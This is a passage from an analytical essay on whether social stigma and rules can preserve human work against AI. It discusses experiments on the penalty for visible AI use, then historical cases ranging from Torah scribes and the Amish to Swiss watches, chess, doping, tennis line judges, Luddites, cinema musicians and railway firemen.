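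That is plausible, but the survey questioned people only once, and those who already approved of AI probably tried it sooner. Other evidence suggests otherwise. Raj and colleagues found no meaningful disclosure penalty for AI-written stories when ChatGPT was newer, but later found one. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues could still predict who would avoid AI more than a year and a half later, though that follow-up measured behavior, not whether objections had weakened. Riley also warns that people may become less comfortable once automation "actually starts happening", and the Harvard survey didn't ask respondents about their own occupations.

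The question is still open. Settling it would require asking the same people the same questions over several years, and recording how much they use AI and whether it has replaced anyone they know. Without the data on job losses, a fall in objections among satisfied users could hide a rise among people who have lost work.

### What happens to people who use AI at work

Disapproval supports a norm only if it changes what people do. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) tested this on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American workers for $10 each to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as bird, truck and oven. Workers chose a category themselves, then saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time. If the AI's answer differed from theirs, they could switch to it. The company would invite 30 per cent of the workers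 back at double the pay, guided by scores from a human resources specialist.

For one randomly chosen group, the specialist would see only how accurate each worker's final answers were. For the others, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task.

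| | AI use hidden from evaluator | AI use visible to evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Correct final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on each first choice, but those choices were no more accurate, and the workers got no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog simulated workers in the hidden group ignoring a random 14 per cent of the recommendations they had accepted, their accuracy fell by about as much. Telling workers that the specialist had been assured of their good record made no difference.

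Almog then paid 93 returning workers to score other workers' profiles. They earned more if they picked partners who went on to answer accurately. Even so, they took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI use, and added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy. Accepting three more AI recommendations therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

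Almog's model of the workers' choice shows how this produces mistakes. If nobody is watching, a worker should switch whenever

confidence in own answer < AI's accuracy − expected penalty for using AI

with a penalty of zero, so anyone less than 85 per cent sure should switch. If workers expect the penalty their peers applied, the cut-off drops to 49 per cent. Someone who is 60 per cent sure would then keep an answer that is more likely to be wrong than the AI's.

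Other studies have found similar disapproval. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), by Reif, Larrick and Soll, reports experiments in which people were judged less favourably for using AI at work. Haiyang Yang and co-authors found in 2025 that physicians thought colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports four studies with 1,219 participants in three countries. Participants judged AI users to have lower moral character than people who did a task unaided, apparently because the AI users seemed to have made less effort.

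### Whether the stigma protects human influence

Almog's workers gained influence, in a narrow sense, when others could see their AI use. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they kept their own 44 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent when their AI use was hidden, so human choices decided more of the results. But the extra decisions were worse, so fewer people outperformed the AI working alone. This would give an employer less reason to pay for a person.

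The stigma might be more useful in public office. When workers were asked which quality they wanted their public feedback to emphasise, 26 per cent of those facing disclosure of their AI use chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 12 per cent of the others. They were afraid of looking like people who let a machine think for them, and a norm against rubber-stamping AI output would need officials to have the same fear. Colleagues would have to enforce the norm by asking officials for their reasons. Counting how often officials overrule the AI would work poorly, because they could overrule it at random, as the image workers in effect did.

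Outside an experiment, people can often avoid the stigma by hiding their AI use. Almog's workers could not hide their use of recommendations, because the system recorded every switch, but text from a chatbot usually leaves no such record. About 30 per cent of the workers asked Almog to leave their AI use out of their public feedback. Ling, Kale and Imas found in 2025 that people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where their answers had few consequences.

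Hiding AI use also weakens the sanction. In the translation example, an agency that automated faced a 50 per cent chance of detection and an $80 loss if detected, for an expected sanction of $40 per contract. If public anger raises the loss to $120 but agencies respond by hiding their AI use, so that the chance of detection falls to a third, the expected sanction is still $40 and clients know less about who translates their documents. Concealment would do more harm in a ministry, where the public could no longer tell which decisions a person had made. Stigma therefore protects human influence best where a record of AI use already exists, and elsewhere it may mostly lead people to hide their use.

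This disapproval also targets the wrong people for protecting jobs. Each of these studies measured disapproval of individuals who use AI, but employers decide whether to replace a whole team. If an agency's translators are ashamed to use AI openly, they may work more slowly than they could, which gives the owner more to gain by replacing them.

### Objections without a price

The Harvard survey asked people to imagine cheaper AI, but no respondent would receive the saving or pay for refusing it. Suppose a human nursery charges $300 a week and an automated one charges $60. Of three parents who say childcare should stay human, one might pay the extra $240, another might pay only $20 extra, and the third might choose the automated nursery and feel bad about it. All three would give the same answer in the survey. People in the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues made harmful trades that they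 still considered inappropriate, and readers who gave AI-labelled stories lower ratings mostly gave up just as much to finish them.

A parent's survey answer may still predict how they would vote, since voting for a rule requires almost no sacrifice from an individual and the rule binds everyone else too. Stated objections are therefore better evidence of which laws people would support than of what they would buy.

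The surveys also don't establish that a norm exists. By Bicchieri's definition, a norm exists only if people believe that others follow the rule and that others think they should follow it too. The surveys mainly measure what respondents themselves think is right. Eriksson and colleagues did ask whether organisations in the country already used AI in each way, which concerns the first of these beliefs (an empirical expectation), but they treated the answers as a measure of experience. They didn't ask what participants thought other people approved of. Almost everyone could object to AI childcare while assuming that other people don't mind it, and by Bicchieri's definition there would then be no norm against it.

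Almog's experiment comes closer, because workers changed their behaviour according to what they expected an evaluator to think. They also had money at stake, but a companion study found that people used AI less when others could see it, even when nothing else was at stake. However, the workers feared looking unsure of their own judgement, and may not have felt any duty to keep humans doing the work. Their peers may also have marked down heavy AI users because they guessed that those users were less skilled. This stigma could disappear quickly if using AI well became a sign of competence.

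## Historical cases in which human work was kept

Experiments and surveys cover a year or two at most, but some rules that reserve work for people, or limit the machines they may use, have lasted for generations. Jewish scribes still copy Torah scrolls by hand, many Amish farmers plough with horses, Swiss firms sell mechanical watches, and chess players may not consult a computer during a game. These cases help show what it took to keep a practice going and how much of the surrounding activity it covered. They can't show how often such rules last, because they are famous only because the old practice survived, and plenty of similar efforts failed.

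### Torah scrolls

A Torah scroll contains the first five books of the Hebrew Bible, and congregations read aloud from it in synagogue. According to My Jewish Learning's *10 Things that Make a Torah Scroll Pasul (Not Kosher)*, a trained scribe must write every word accurately, in special calligraphy, on animal parchment. Printing has been a cheaper way to copy the text since the fifteenth century, and Hebrew printers had published the same five books by 1482. Jews adopted the printed version for study, and almost all ordinary Bibles came to be printed, but scribes continued to write the scrolls for ritual reading by hand.

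A new Torah scroll typically costs tens of thousands of dollars, because a scribe needs about a year to write its 304,805 letters. A printed copy usually costs less than $100. But a congregation needs few scrolls and keeps them for a long time. If 200 households pay $50,000 for one and use it for 50 years, the cost is $5 per household per year.

Jewish law also commands individuals to write a scroll, and obeying that command would be far more expensive. Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Tefillin, Mezuzah and the Torah Scroll*, an annotated edition of a twelfth-century legal code, explains that hiring a professional is preferable, since most people can't write one as well. Few people even hire one. An essay on YUTorah cites Rabbi Feinstein's argument that nobody has to perform such a commandment at great expense. When cost became a problem, then, people bought fewer scrolls but didn't change how they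 were written.

Scribes and rabbis enforce the rule by inspecting scrolls, and a congregation may not use one that nobody has checked. The scribe Avrohom Dovid Wolffe warns that one small error can invalidate a whole scroll. Computers now help with the checking. HaSoferet's *Computer-aided proofreading, type 2* describes how an operator scans the columns and software reads the letters, compares them with the correct text and lists anything doubtful. The scribe then makes the repairs. Wolffe cautions that most computer checks catch only missing or extra letters, so a person must still check how the letters are formed.

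Copying Torah scrolls by hand has not kept out errors from printed guides, since one faulty guide can mislead many scribes. In 2024 VINnews' *Finally, the Truth About the Erroneous Newly Written Sifrei Torah* reported mistakes in recent scrolls that apparently came from a printed guide that scribes copy. Rabbi Shlomo Miller ruled that congregations should check scrolls from the previous three years for three telltale errors.

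The rule has survived partly because the people who use scrolls don't accept a printed one as a substitute. A few rabbis approved silk-screened religious texts around 2000, but most authorities rejected them. HaSoferet's *What is writing?* suggests that pen and ink still seem more like real writing, even to people who type everything. A printed scroll would be much cheaper, but a synagogue could not use it for its intended purpose.

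Torah scribes have very little influence over what they write, since changing one letter makes the scroll invalid. Rabbis have more, because they decide what counts as valid. The rule that scrolls be handwritten also long protected the men who already did this work, as Orthodox tradition reserves it for men. The first woman with traditional training and certification as a scribe qualified only in 2003. The printing press changed who could own and study the text, which probably affected Jewish life far more than how scrolls were made.

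### The Amish and their technology

The Amish, a Christian group in North America who travel by horse and buggy, apply such rules to most of daily life. Each congregation follows an Ordnung, a mostly unwritten set of rules on dress, conduct and technology. Members meet to review it twice a year, before communion. Only men can be ministers, and the bishop's opinion is very influential, but all baptised members, including women, must agree to the rules. At these meetings everyone learns what the others do and what they think people should do, which are the two expectations in Bicchieri's definition of a norm.

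An Amish district generally has only 20 to 40 households, according to the Young Center at Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), so neighbours soon notice a car in the yard. The congregation forgives a member who breaks a rule and confesses. It excommunicates one who refuses to confess, and the others then shun that person, for instance by not sharing a table with them or accepting goods from their hand. Only people who promised at baptism, as young adults, to keep the Ordnung face shunning.

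The Amish judge a technology by how they expect it to affect family and community, and they often let members use devices that they don't let them own. Church leaders in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, turned against telephones in the home around 1910. Families still needed to call a doctor, so in the 1930s districts began to allow shared telephones in small sheds at the end of a lane, where calls wouldn't interrupt dinner.

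Many Amish farmers in Lancaster County are allowed to run a tractor at the barn to power other machinery, but must use horses or mules in the field. Some use horses to pull a hay baler that has its own engine. The tractors have steel wheels, which make them unpleasant to drive on roads and so hard to use in place of a car. The sociologist Donald Kraybill, in *The Riddle of Amish Culture*, interprets such arrangements as negotiations with modern life. They keep farms small and leave work for children and neighbours, though they look inconsistent to outsiders.

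The Amish lose money and convenience by following these rules, which have also split congregations. In 1966, some Lancaster families left because of disputes over modern farm equipment and other matters. The Young Center lists resolving church conflicts among the reasons people start new settlements. Someone who dislikes a rule can therefore move to a district with a different one without leaving the Amish, which may help the wider group survive disagreements that would make a single national rule unworkable.

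The Young Center estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of the children join the church. At those rates, two parents raise about 4.25 children who stay Amish, so the population roughly doubles each generation. A group with families this large could lose more than half its children and still not shrink. Few outsiders join, so the growth is weak evidence that other people would choose the same rules. Amish children also usually leave school after the eighth grade, at about 14, which makes many outside careers harder to take up.

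The rules have not kept the Amish on farms. The population grew faster than the supply of land near the old settlements, and that land became expensive. In the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement in northern Indiana, more than half of working-age men had factory jobs before the 2008 recession, many of them building recreational vehicles, and fewer than a fifth farmed. Others run carpentry shops and building firms. The Young Center lists specialised non-farm work among the attractions of new settlements. A man who works in a factory may use power tools there that he couldn't have at home.

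A rule that depends on neighbours noticing violations is harder to enforce for mobile phones than for tractors, because a phone fits in a pocket. Much the same is true of AI on a laptop.

Of all these cases, the Amish have kept the most influence over their own lives. They lost much of their farm work but kept the power to decide together which machines to accept, which matters more. But they are only about 0.1 per cent of the population of the United States and Canada, and have almost no say over what the rest adopt. They also depend on that larger economy, selling to it, buying its engines and using its hospitals. A country that refused efficient technology could get this kind of support only from other countries.

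### Swiss mechanical watches

No religious or professional rule required anyone to buy mechanical watches, which run on a spring and gears. Swiss makers dominated the trade until battery-powered quartz watches arrived at the end of the 1960s. Quartz watches kept better time with fewer parts, and their price fell by a factor of 100 in the 1970s. Raffaelli (2013), in *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field*, reports that in a decade the Swiss share of world watch exports fell from 55 to about 30 per cent by value and from 45 to 10 per cent by number.

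By 2008 Switzerland again had 55 per cent of the value of world watch exports, mainly because of expensive mechanical watches. The average export price that year was $2,612 for a Swiss mechanical watch, $211 for a Swiss quartz watch and $2 for a Chinese watch. Figures for later years come from the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports* (2025).

| Year | Swiss mechanical watches exported | Share of Swiss watches exported | Share of their value |
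|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.3 million | 16.5% | over 70% |
| 2018 | 7.5 million | 32% | 82% |
| 2024 | 5.4 million | 35% | 86% |

Between 2018 and 2024 the number of Swiss mechanical watches sold fell by 29 per cent, and their share of units rose only because sales of Swiss quartz watches fell even faster. The total value of mechanical watches still rose by 30 per cent, because their average export price went up from about 2,200 to 4,000 Swiss francs.

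In *Technology Reemergence*, Raffaelli (2019) studied how the recovery happened, using interviews, company records and 700 advertisements that Swiss watch companies placed in trade journals from 1970 to 2008. The share of advertisements mentioning that a watch was mechanical rose from 8 per cent in 1984 to 78 per cent in 2006. The share mentioning when the company was founded rose from about 5 per cent before 1983 to 28 per cent from 1990 onwards. Raffaelli argues that the makers gave the old technology a new meaning. They sold it as craftsmanship and a mark of status, rebuilt the community of mechanical watchmakers and won over enthusiasts, instead of competing with quartz on accuracy.

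That account is persuasive about how the watches were sold, but advertisements can't show what caused the recovery. Companies may have advertised heritage because customers had already begun to pay for it. The Swatch, a cheap plastic quartz watch launched in 1983, also helped the recovery by bringing in money and customers, and Swiss firms then reinvested in mechanical watches.

The historian Pierre-Yves Donzé disputes that quartz caused the Swiss watch industry's crisis. chmandaue's *Perceptions during the Swiss Crisis* quotes his conclusion that the Swiss mainly fell behind in production methods. Donzé (2017) describes the industry as an industrial district that the state protected until the 1960s, which sheltered its firms from the need to reorganise. If he is right, part of the recovery came from more efficient factories and was less of a victory for handwork than it seems. Machines also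 make many of the parts in a mechanical watch.

The label "Swiss made" has legal force. The *Ordinance on the Use of «Switzerland» or «Swiss» for Watches* (1971) now requires a Swiss movement, final inspection in Switzerland, and at least 60 per cent of manufacturing costs there. The Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *The criteria for strengthening the Swiss made label* explains that the minimum for the movement rose from 50 to 60 per cent in 2017. The rule protects work done in Switzerland, whether people or machines do it, and it also covers quartz watches.

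Policing counterfeit watches takes constant effort. In 2025 the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry took part in 3,672 seizures and had more than 1.3 million online listings removed. A label for human-made books or music would probably need similar policing if it raised prices much, and fakes would be harder to identify than counterfeit watches, which investigators can take apart.

Jobs in Swiss watchmaking came back slowly. The Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Watch industry workforce reaches record high* (2023) puts the workforce at nearly 90,000 in 1970, 30,000 in 1988 and 60,823 in 2022. Swissinfo's *Swiss watch industry records first job decline since Covid* gives 64,807 for September 2025, still more than a quarter below 1970. Someone who lost a watchmaking job at 45 in the late 1970s would have reached retirement age before the industry recovered much. These totals include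 quartz watchmakers and office workers, so they overstate how many jobs the taste for mechanical watches supports.

The recovery also depends on rich customers. Morgan Stanley estimates that watches priced above 50,000 francs made up 1.4 per cent of exported units in 2025 and 37 per cent of export value, according to Revolution's *What we can learn from Morgan Stanley’s Ninth Annual Swiss Watch Report*. Four brands had 55 per cent of sales. Exports of mechanical watches priced below 500 francs rose by 23.8 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in the first half of 2026* (2026). This may be a sign of wider demand, but half a year is too short to establish a trend.

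Swiss mechanical watches give some support to Imas's argument about the relational sector, because people paid more for an inferior timekeeper once they valued how it was made. But only one in 280 of the roughly 1.2 billion watches produced worldwide in 2008 was a Swiss mechanical watch. Hardly anyone needs these watches to tell the time, although their makers still decide what a luxury watch looks like.

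### Chess after computers became stronger

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. A free program on a phone can now beat any human player. People kept playing anyway, and Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Programs also play one another in online championships at a far higher standard, but they draw much smaller audiences because most spectators want to see what a person can work out under pressure.

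Human chess needs a rule against computer help. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) forbids players to have an electronic device at the venue without the arbiter's approval. A player who breaks this rule loses the game, and cheating can lead to a ban of several years. Organisers search players with metal detectors. They also sometimes delay broadcasts so that an accomplice can't use a computer to find a move and signal it to the player in time.

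In July 2019 the Latvian-Czech grandmaster Igors Rausis was caught with a phone in a toilet during a tournament in Strasbourg. FIDE banned him for six years and took away his title. Such direct evidence is rare, so investigators also use statistics. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan developed a method that compares a player's moves with those a chess program prefers, and estimates how unlikely the agreement would be for an honest player of that rating. The threshold has to be very strict, because if a test wrongly flags one honest performance in 10,000, a federation that runs it on 100,000 performances would accuse about ten innocent people.

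Suspicions of cheating can do damage even when they are never proven. In September 2022 the world chess champion, Magnus Carlsen, withdrew from a tournament in St. Louis after losing to Hans Niemann. Niemann admitted that he had cheated online when he was younger but denied ever cheating over the board. Carlsen later accused him of cheating more than he had admitted. FIDE investigated and found no statistical evidence that Niemann had cheated over the board, and it fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason. A norm against hidden help therefore needs some protection for people who are wrongly suspected, including those suspected by schools and publishers that try to detect AI writing.

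In correspondence chess, players have days to choose each move, and the international federation permits computer help. Nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. Correspondence chess survives, but few people follow it. Over-the-board chess banned computer help, which preserved the contest that most players and spectators cared about.

The ban applies only during the game. Professionals spend much of their time beforehand studying openings with computers and memorising what they find. After DeepMind published games by its program AlphaZero in 2017 and 2018, some leading players began to push the pawns at the edge of the board more often, as the program did. Commentators and spectators follow a computer's running estimate of who is ahead. Some players have turned to a version of chess that shuffles the starting position, partly to escape memorising openings.

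In chess, people kept the game, its prizes and control of its rules, but lost most of their authority over which moves are good. That loss matters little because nothing outside the game depends on the moves. A court that kept human judges but trained them on AI rulings, and evaluated their work by how closely it matched an AI's, would give up much more.

### Doping in sport

Doping in sport shows how badly a rule can work when people benefit from breaking it and are hard to catch. Sports federations forbid performance-enhancing drugs, and the World Anti-Doping Agency, founded in 1999, coordinates the rules. An intentional first offence usually brings a four-year ban. Top athletes have to tell testers where to find them for one hour every day, which is more surveillance than most professions would accept. Three failures within 12 months count as an offence.

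Laboratories nevertheless find banned substances in only about 1 per cent of samples. In 2018, Rolf Ulrich and co-authors used anonymous surveys of 2,167 athletes at two 2011 competitions to estimate how many had doped in the previous year. Their estimates were 44 per cent at the World Championships in Athletics and 57 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games. At those events, 0.5 and 3.6 per cent of tests, respectively, were positive.

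To protect the athletes in the surveys, each one randomly got either a harmless question or the one about doping. Only the athlete knew which, so nobody else could tell what any one athlete had admitted. Suppose a third get the harmless question, to which half of people would say yes. If 46 per cent of all athletes say yes, about 17 points come from the harmless question. The other 29 points come from the two-thirds who got the doping question, so about 44 per cent of that group have doped.

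These estimates may be too high, because athletes who misread the instructions or answered carelessly could have added false admissions. Researchers who used another method at the same events got considerably lower figures, though still far above the share of positive tests. The survey results are also hard to compare with the test results, because the survey covered a year and a test detects many drugs for only a few days or weeks.

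Even so, the gap between doping and detection is alarming. If 44 per cent of athletes dope and tests catch 0.5 per cent, about one doper in 90 fails a test at the event. If that were the only risk, a ban would deter an athlete only if the loss from it were nearly 90 times the gain from doping. Testing at other times and long-term blood records raise the risk by an unknown amount. Athletes who suspect their rivals of doping also have less reason to abstain, as with Bicchieri's townspeople and the thieves.

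The people who enforce a rule can also help break it. An investigation led by the Canadian lawyer Richard McLaren concluded in 2016 that a Russian state doping scheme had involved or benefited more than 1,000 athletes. Officials had tampered with the drug tests they were responsible for. Rivalry between states led Russia to break a rule that all of them had publicly accepted, and Kulveit and colleagues fear the same for any agreement to limit AI.

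Rules work much better against help that everyone can see. Swimmers set 43 world records at the 2009 world championships in Rome, many in polyurethane suits that made them more buoyant. The international federation banned the suits from January 2010, and they disappeared from major competitions at once. Officials could check a suit by looking at it. A norm against AI would be more like the suit ban where people work in public, as in a live debate, and more like the rules against doping where someone works alone and hands in the result.

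Athletes still decide who wins in the sense that they run the race themselves. But the public can't tell how much of a performance comes from training and how much from doping. Testing burdens honest athletes, and cheating harms them.

### Tennis line judges

Tennis kept human players but replaced most line judges with cameras. Starting in 2006, players could use a camera system to challenge a line judge's call. In 2020 the US Open replaced line judges with cameras on most courts to reduce the number of people present during the pandemic, and in 2021 it did so on every court. The Australian Open also went fully electronic in 2021. The men's professional tour and Wimbledon followed in 2025. Wimbledon had used line judges for 147 years, with about 300 at recent tournaments.

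The French Open was the only one of the four biggest tennis tournaments to keep line judges in 2025, and its organisers said they would keep them in 2026 too. It is played on clay, where the ball leaves a mark that the umpire can inspect. The French federation also takes pride in the officials it trains. Below the main tours, many events still rely on people because line-calling cameras are expensive.

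Tennis authorities control entry to their competitions, so no cheaper rival forced them to remove line judges. They could have kept the judges as easily as they keep human players, but they removed them because players and spectators wanted accurate calls and few cared who made them. A closed group can protect human work from competition, but only if its members want to.

Wimbledon still has chair umpires, but they have much less to decide. During a match in July 2025, an operator had mistakenly switched off part of the camera system that calls the lines, and it missed a ball that landed well out. The umpire stopped play and had the players repeat the point. Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova would have won the point and the game if the ball had been called out. Wimbledon apologised and changed the system so that operators could no longer switch off the tracking. One incident proves little about umpires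 in general, but here the organisers responded by reducing what people could do rather than by giving the umpire more practice at calling the lines.

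## Historical cases in which human work was lost

Tennis replaced most of its line judges within about five years, and few people tried to stop it. Other workers had much stronger protection. Governments banned the loom that threatened ribbon weavers. Americans sent in three million coupons in support of cinema musicians. Contracts kept firemen on diesel engines, and passengers were afraid to ride in a lift without an operator. All these groups eventually lost most of their work, though some kept it decades longer than they otherwise would have.

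### Weavers, knitters and croppers

A weaver using an ordinary hand loom made one silk ribbon at a time. The ribbon loom, which Dutch weavers were using by the early seventeenth century, let one person make several at once. Guilds, the associations of master craftsmen that controlled trades in many European towns, wanted ribbons made in the old way by people who had served an apprenticeship, and they asked governments to ban the new loom. The Dutch authorities restricted it in 1623 and allowed it with conditions in 1661. The Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout the German lands in 1685, and a later emperor renewed the ban in 1719. Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765.

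Basel, in Switzerland, lay outside the emperor's reach. Weavers there rebuilt a Dutch ribbon loom around 1670, gaining an edge over their French competitors, according to the Historisches Museum Basel. People in the surrounding countryside worked the looms at home, where town guilds usually had little control. The German ban may have protected some weavers for as long as 80 years, but partly by letting the trade grow in places without a ban instead. Ribbons also looked much the same whichever loom had made them, so customers had no reason to enforce the guilds' rule.

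The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines from 1811 onwards in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The stocking knitters of the Midlands objected to employers who used the knitting frame to make shoddy goods at low pay. They were mostly not the enemies of technology that Luddites are famous for being, since they rented frames from their masters and worked on them at home, and the frame had been invented more than 200 years earlier. The historian Adrian Randall quotes a letter threatening to hang one employer if he gives out any more work "without it is full fashion full price and proper size". A full-fashioned stocking was knitted in the shape of a leg, while workers made cheaper ones by cutting up flat pieces of knitted cloth and sewing them together.

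The Luddites also wanted minimum wages and a bar on workers who had not served an apprenticeship, according to Macmillan's *Zooming In*, a textbook feature. An act of 1799 had made trade unions illegal, so they had few lawful ways to press these demands. Between March 1811 and February 1812 the Luddites smashed about a thousand frames, causing £6,000 to £10,000 of damage according to The Victorian Web. Some employers raised pay for a while. A bill to regulate the trade passed the House of Commons in 1812, but the Lords rejected it.

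In Yorkshire the Luddites did object to machines. Most of them were croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds. Murray State University notes that English law had banned the gig mill, which raised the nap of the cloth before cropping, since the reign of Edward VI in the mid-sixteenth century. Some manufacturers used gig mills anyway, and Parliament repealed the ban in 1809. The shearing frame threatened the croppers even more directly, because it mechanised the cutting. In another of the letters in Randall's account, the writer orders an owner to pull down "those detestable Shearing Frames". History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* dates the first major attacks in the county to January 1812.

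The government sent in thousands of troops, made frame-breaking punishable by death, and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. According to an 1817 count, Yorkshire had 72 gig mills, up from 5 in 1806, and only 763 of 3,378 croppers were in full work. The attacks therefore delayed the machines by a few years at most. The old law may have delayed them much longer, though patchy enforcement makes it hard to say how long.

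The knitters' rule about pay and quality could have coexisted with new machines because it didn't require any particular way of making stockings. That made it easier to defend in Parliament but weaker as protection for human work. A similar rule for translation, setting a standard and a price for every text, would protect translators only until AI could meet the standard.

### Cinema musicians and recorded sound

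Silent films needed live music. According to Leiter's *The Musicians and Petrillo* (1953), 22,000 musicians played in American cinemas in 1926, nearly a fifth of the members of the American Federation of Musicians. They had unusual bargaining power because, as the union's president, Joseph Weber, explained in *President Weber's Annual Report* (1931), a factory could make up lost production after a strike, but a theatre that closed for a night could never recover the lost income.

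Warner Brothers brought synchronised sound to New York cinemas in 1926. A 15-piece orchestra cost $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large cinema cost at most $15,000. Leaving aside running costs, the equipment paid for itself in about four months. Cinemas employed more than 19,000 musicians in 1929, fewer than 14,000 a year later and about 4,100 by 1934. The Depression worsened the job losses, but they had begun while audiences were still growing.

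Contracts limited musicians' losses at first. In 1927 musicians in St. Louis won seven weeks' full pay for sitting through sound films without playing, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010), an article in a musicians' magazine that draws on the historian Robin Kelley. Elsewhere, some cinemas paid orchestras to play for 90 seconds between shows. Strikes in Omaha, Seattle, Chicago and other cities in 1928 did not stop the layoffs. By 1931 Weber admitted that the union could no longer close a single theatre by refusing to play. In about five years, the musicians had lost the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

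Weber thought the union could not block the technology, so it appealed to the public. From 1929 it bought space in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines. Time's *Music* describes an early advertisement in which a robot plucked a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. The union said little about jobs and argued that mechanical music debased the art. It invited readers to join a Music Defense League by signing a coupon that opposed the removal of live music from theatres. Readers returned more than three million coupons. The campaign cost nearly $1 million over two years, and Leiter thinks it slowed the loss of jobs slightly.

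Meanwhile, weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930. The people who signed the coupon may well have meant it, but it did not ask them to stay away from cinemas that had dismissed their orchestras, so it created no sanction. Even if every coupon came from a different person, the signers made up only about 2 per cent of Americans, far below the quarter or so that changed the convention in the naming game run by Centola and colleagues. Many of them probably also liked hearing actors speak, and few cinemas offered a talking film with a full orchestra at the same price.

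The New York branch finally tried sanctions in 1936. It picketed cinemas, called for a boycott of those without musicians, and handed out 50,000 buttons. By then most people had been watching sound films for years. The cinemas made no concessions, the national union refused to support the campaign, and the branch gave up in July 1937.

### The recording ban of 1942

James Petrillo, who became the union's president in 1940, saw that musicians had one advantage over most workers threatened by machines, because they made the records that replaced them. In Senate testimony published by the broadcasters' association, NAB (1943), he predicted that if musicians kept recording there would be "no livelihood for the professional musician in two years." Union members stopped making records on 1 August 1942, except for the war effort.

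A Gallup poll that summer found 73 per cent of the public in favour of legal action to stop Petrillo and 12 per cent against. Yet the ban achieved more than the popular newspaper campaign, because the union controlled nearly all the people who could make a saleable record. It had recently absorbed the leading solo performers. The Boston Symphony Orchestra, the last important group outside the union, joined in November 1942 after the union cut off its broadcasts, recordings and guest soloists. British musicians helped by blocking exports of records to America. The record companies tried singers with vocal backing, harmonica players and bands under false names, without much success.

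Competition then helped the union. Decca settled in September 1943 and could record new songs while Columbia and RCA Victor could not. The violinist Jascha Heifetz left RCA Victor for Decca to record again (Wald, *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry*). Columbia and RCA Victor feared that other artists would follow. They gave in after 27 months, in November 1944, a few weeks after Petrillo refused President Roosevelt's request to end the ban.

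Record companies agreed to pay between a quarter of a cent and five cents on each record costing up to $2, and 2.5 per cent of the price of more expensive ones. The money went into a fund that hired musicians to give free public concerts. By 1947 it had collected $4.5 million, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), the body that now runs it. That was less than cinemas had paid musicians every five weeks in 1929. The union also dropped its aim of keeping records off the radio, and stations went on playing them without paying anything under the settlement.

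Congress soon weakened what the union had won. The Lea Act of 1946 stopped it from making broadcasters pay for the use of recordings, and the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 outlawed a fund under the union's sole control. A second recording ban, lasting most of 1948, saved the fund, but control of it passed to an independent trustee. The bans gave musicians a small share of the gains from recording but did not noticeably delay its spread.

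The result is hard to generalise because the ban took place during a war. Shellac, a raw material for records, was so scarce that companies couldn't have pressed many anyway, and the war kept them from moving sessions to Europe. They had also stockpiled enough recordings before the ban to last more than a year. A company with an AI model trained on existing music could keep generating more without running out in the same way, so a similar strike would probably work only before the model was trained, or where listeners insist on new work by particular people. Current union contracts on AI have to account for that difference.

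### Firemen on engines without a fire

The fireman on a steam locomotive tended the fire that made the steam. Diesel locomotives, which began to replace steam in the 1930s, have no such fire. The firemen's union still negotiated agreements from 1933 onwards to keep its members in the cab, and in 1937 nearly all American railways signed a National Diesel Agreement that required a fireman on practically every diesel. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts the dispute in detail in *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. the Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (1967).

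The unions defended the fireman's post as a matter of safety, since a second person could watch the track and help the driver. They enforced it by threatening to strike, even over minor cases. In 1947 the firemen's union held a strike vote among its members on the Pennsylvania Railroad over three small yard engines that ran without firemen, according to the Presidential Emergency Board's *PEB 061 Report*. Few outsiders agreed with the union. *Time* called the practice "featherbedding", a common insult for work that exists only to provide jobs.

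By 1956 railways were losing business to other forms of transport and wanted to drop the firemen. They agreed to wait three years, then gave formal notice in 1959 that they would remove firemen from freight and yard engines. A presidential commission, mediators and an emergency board all failed to settle the dispute. In March 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that the legal procedures were exhausted, which left the railways free to impose new rules and the unions free to strike. With a national stoppage close, Congress passed a law in August that forced both sides to accept arbitration, which it had never done in peacetime.

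The arbitrators let the railways abolish 90 per cent of the firemen's posts, but firemen with more than ten years' service kept a job until they retired or resigned. Those with two to ten years were entitled to a comparable job, and those with less got severance pay. The railways removed 18,000 firemen and paid out about $36 million, an average of $2,000 each. When the award, which Congress had imposed for two years, expired in 1966, the unions argued that the old rules should return. The appeals court held that the reduced crews remained the legal default until the two sides agreed on something else. The dispute continued until 1972, when the union accepted that the remaining posts would disappear as their holders left.

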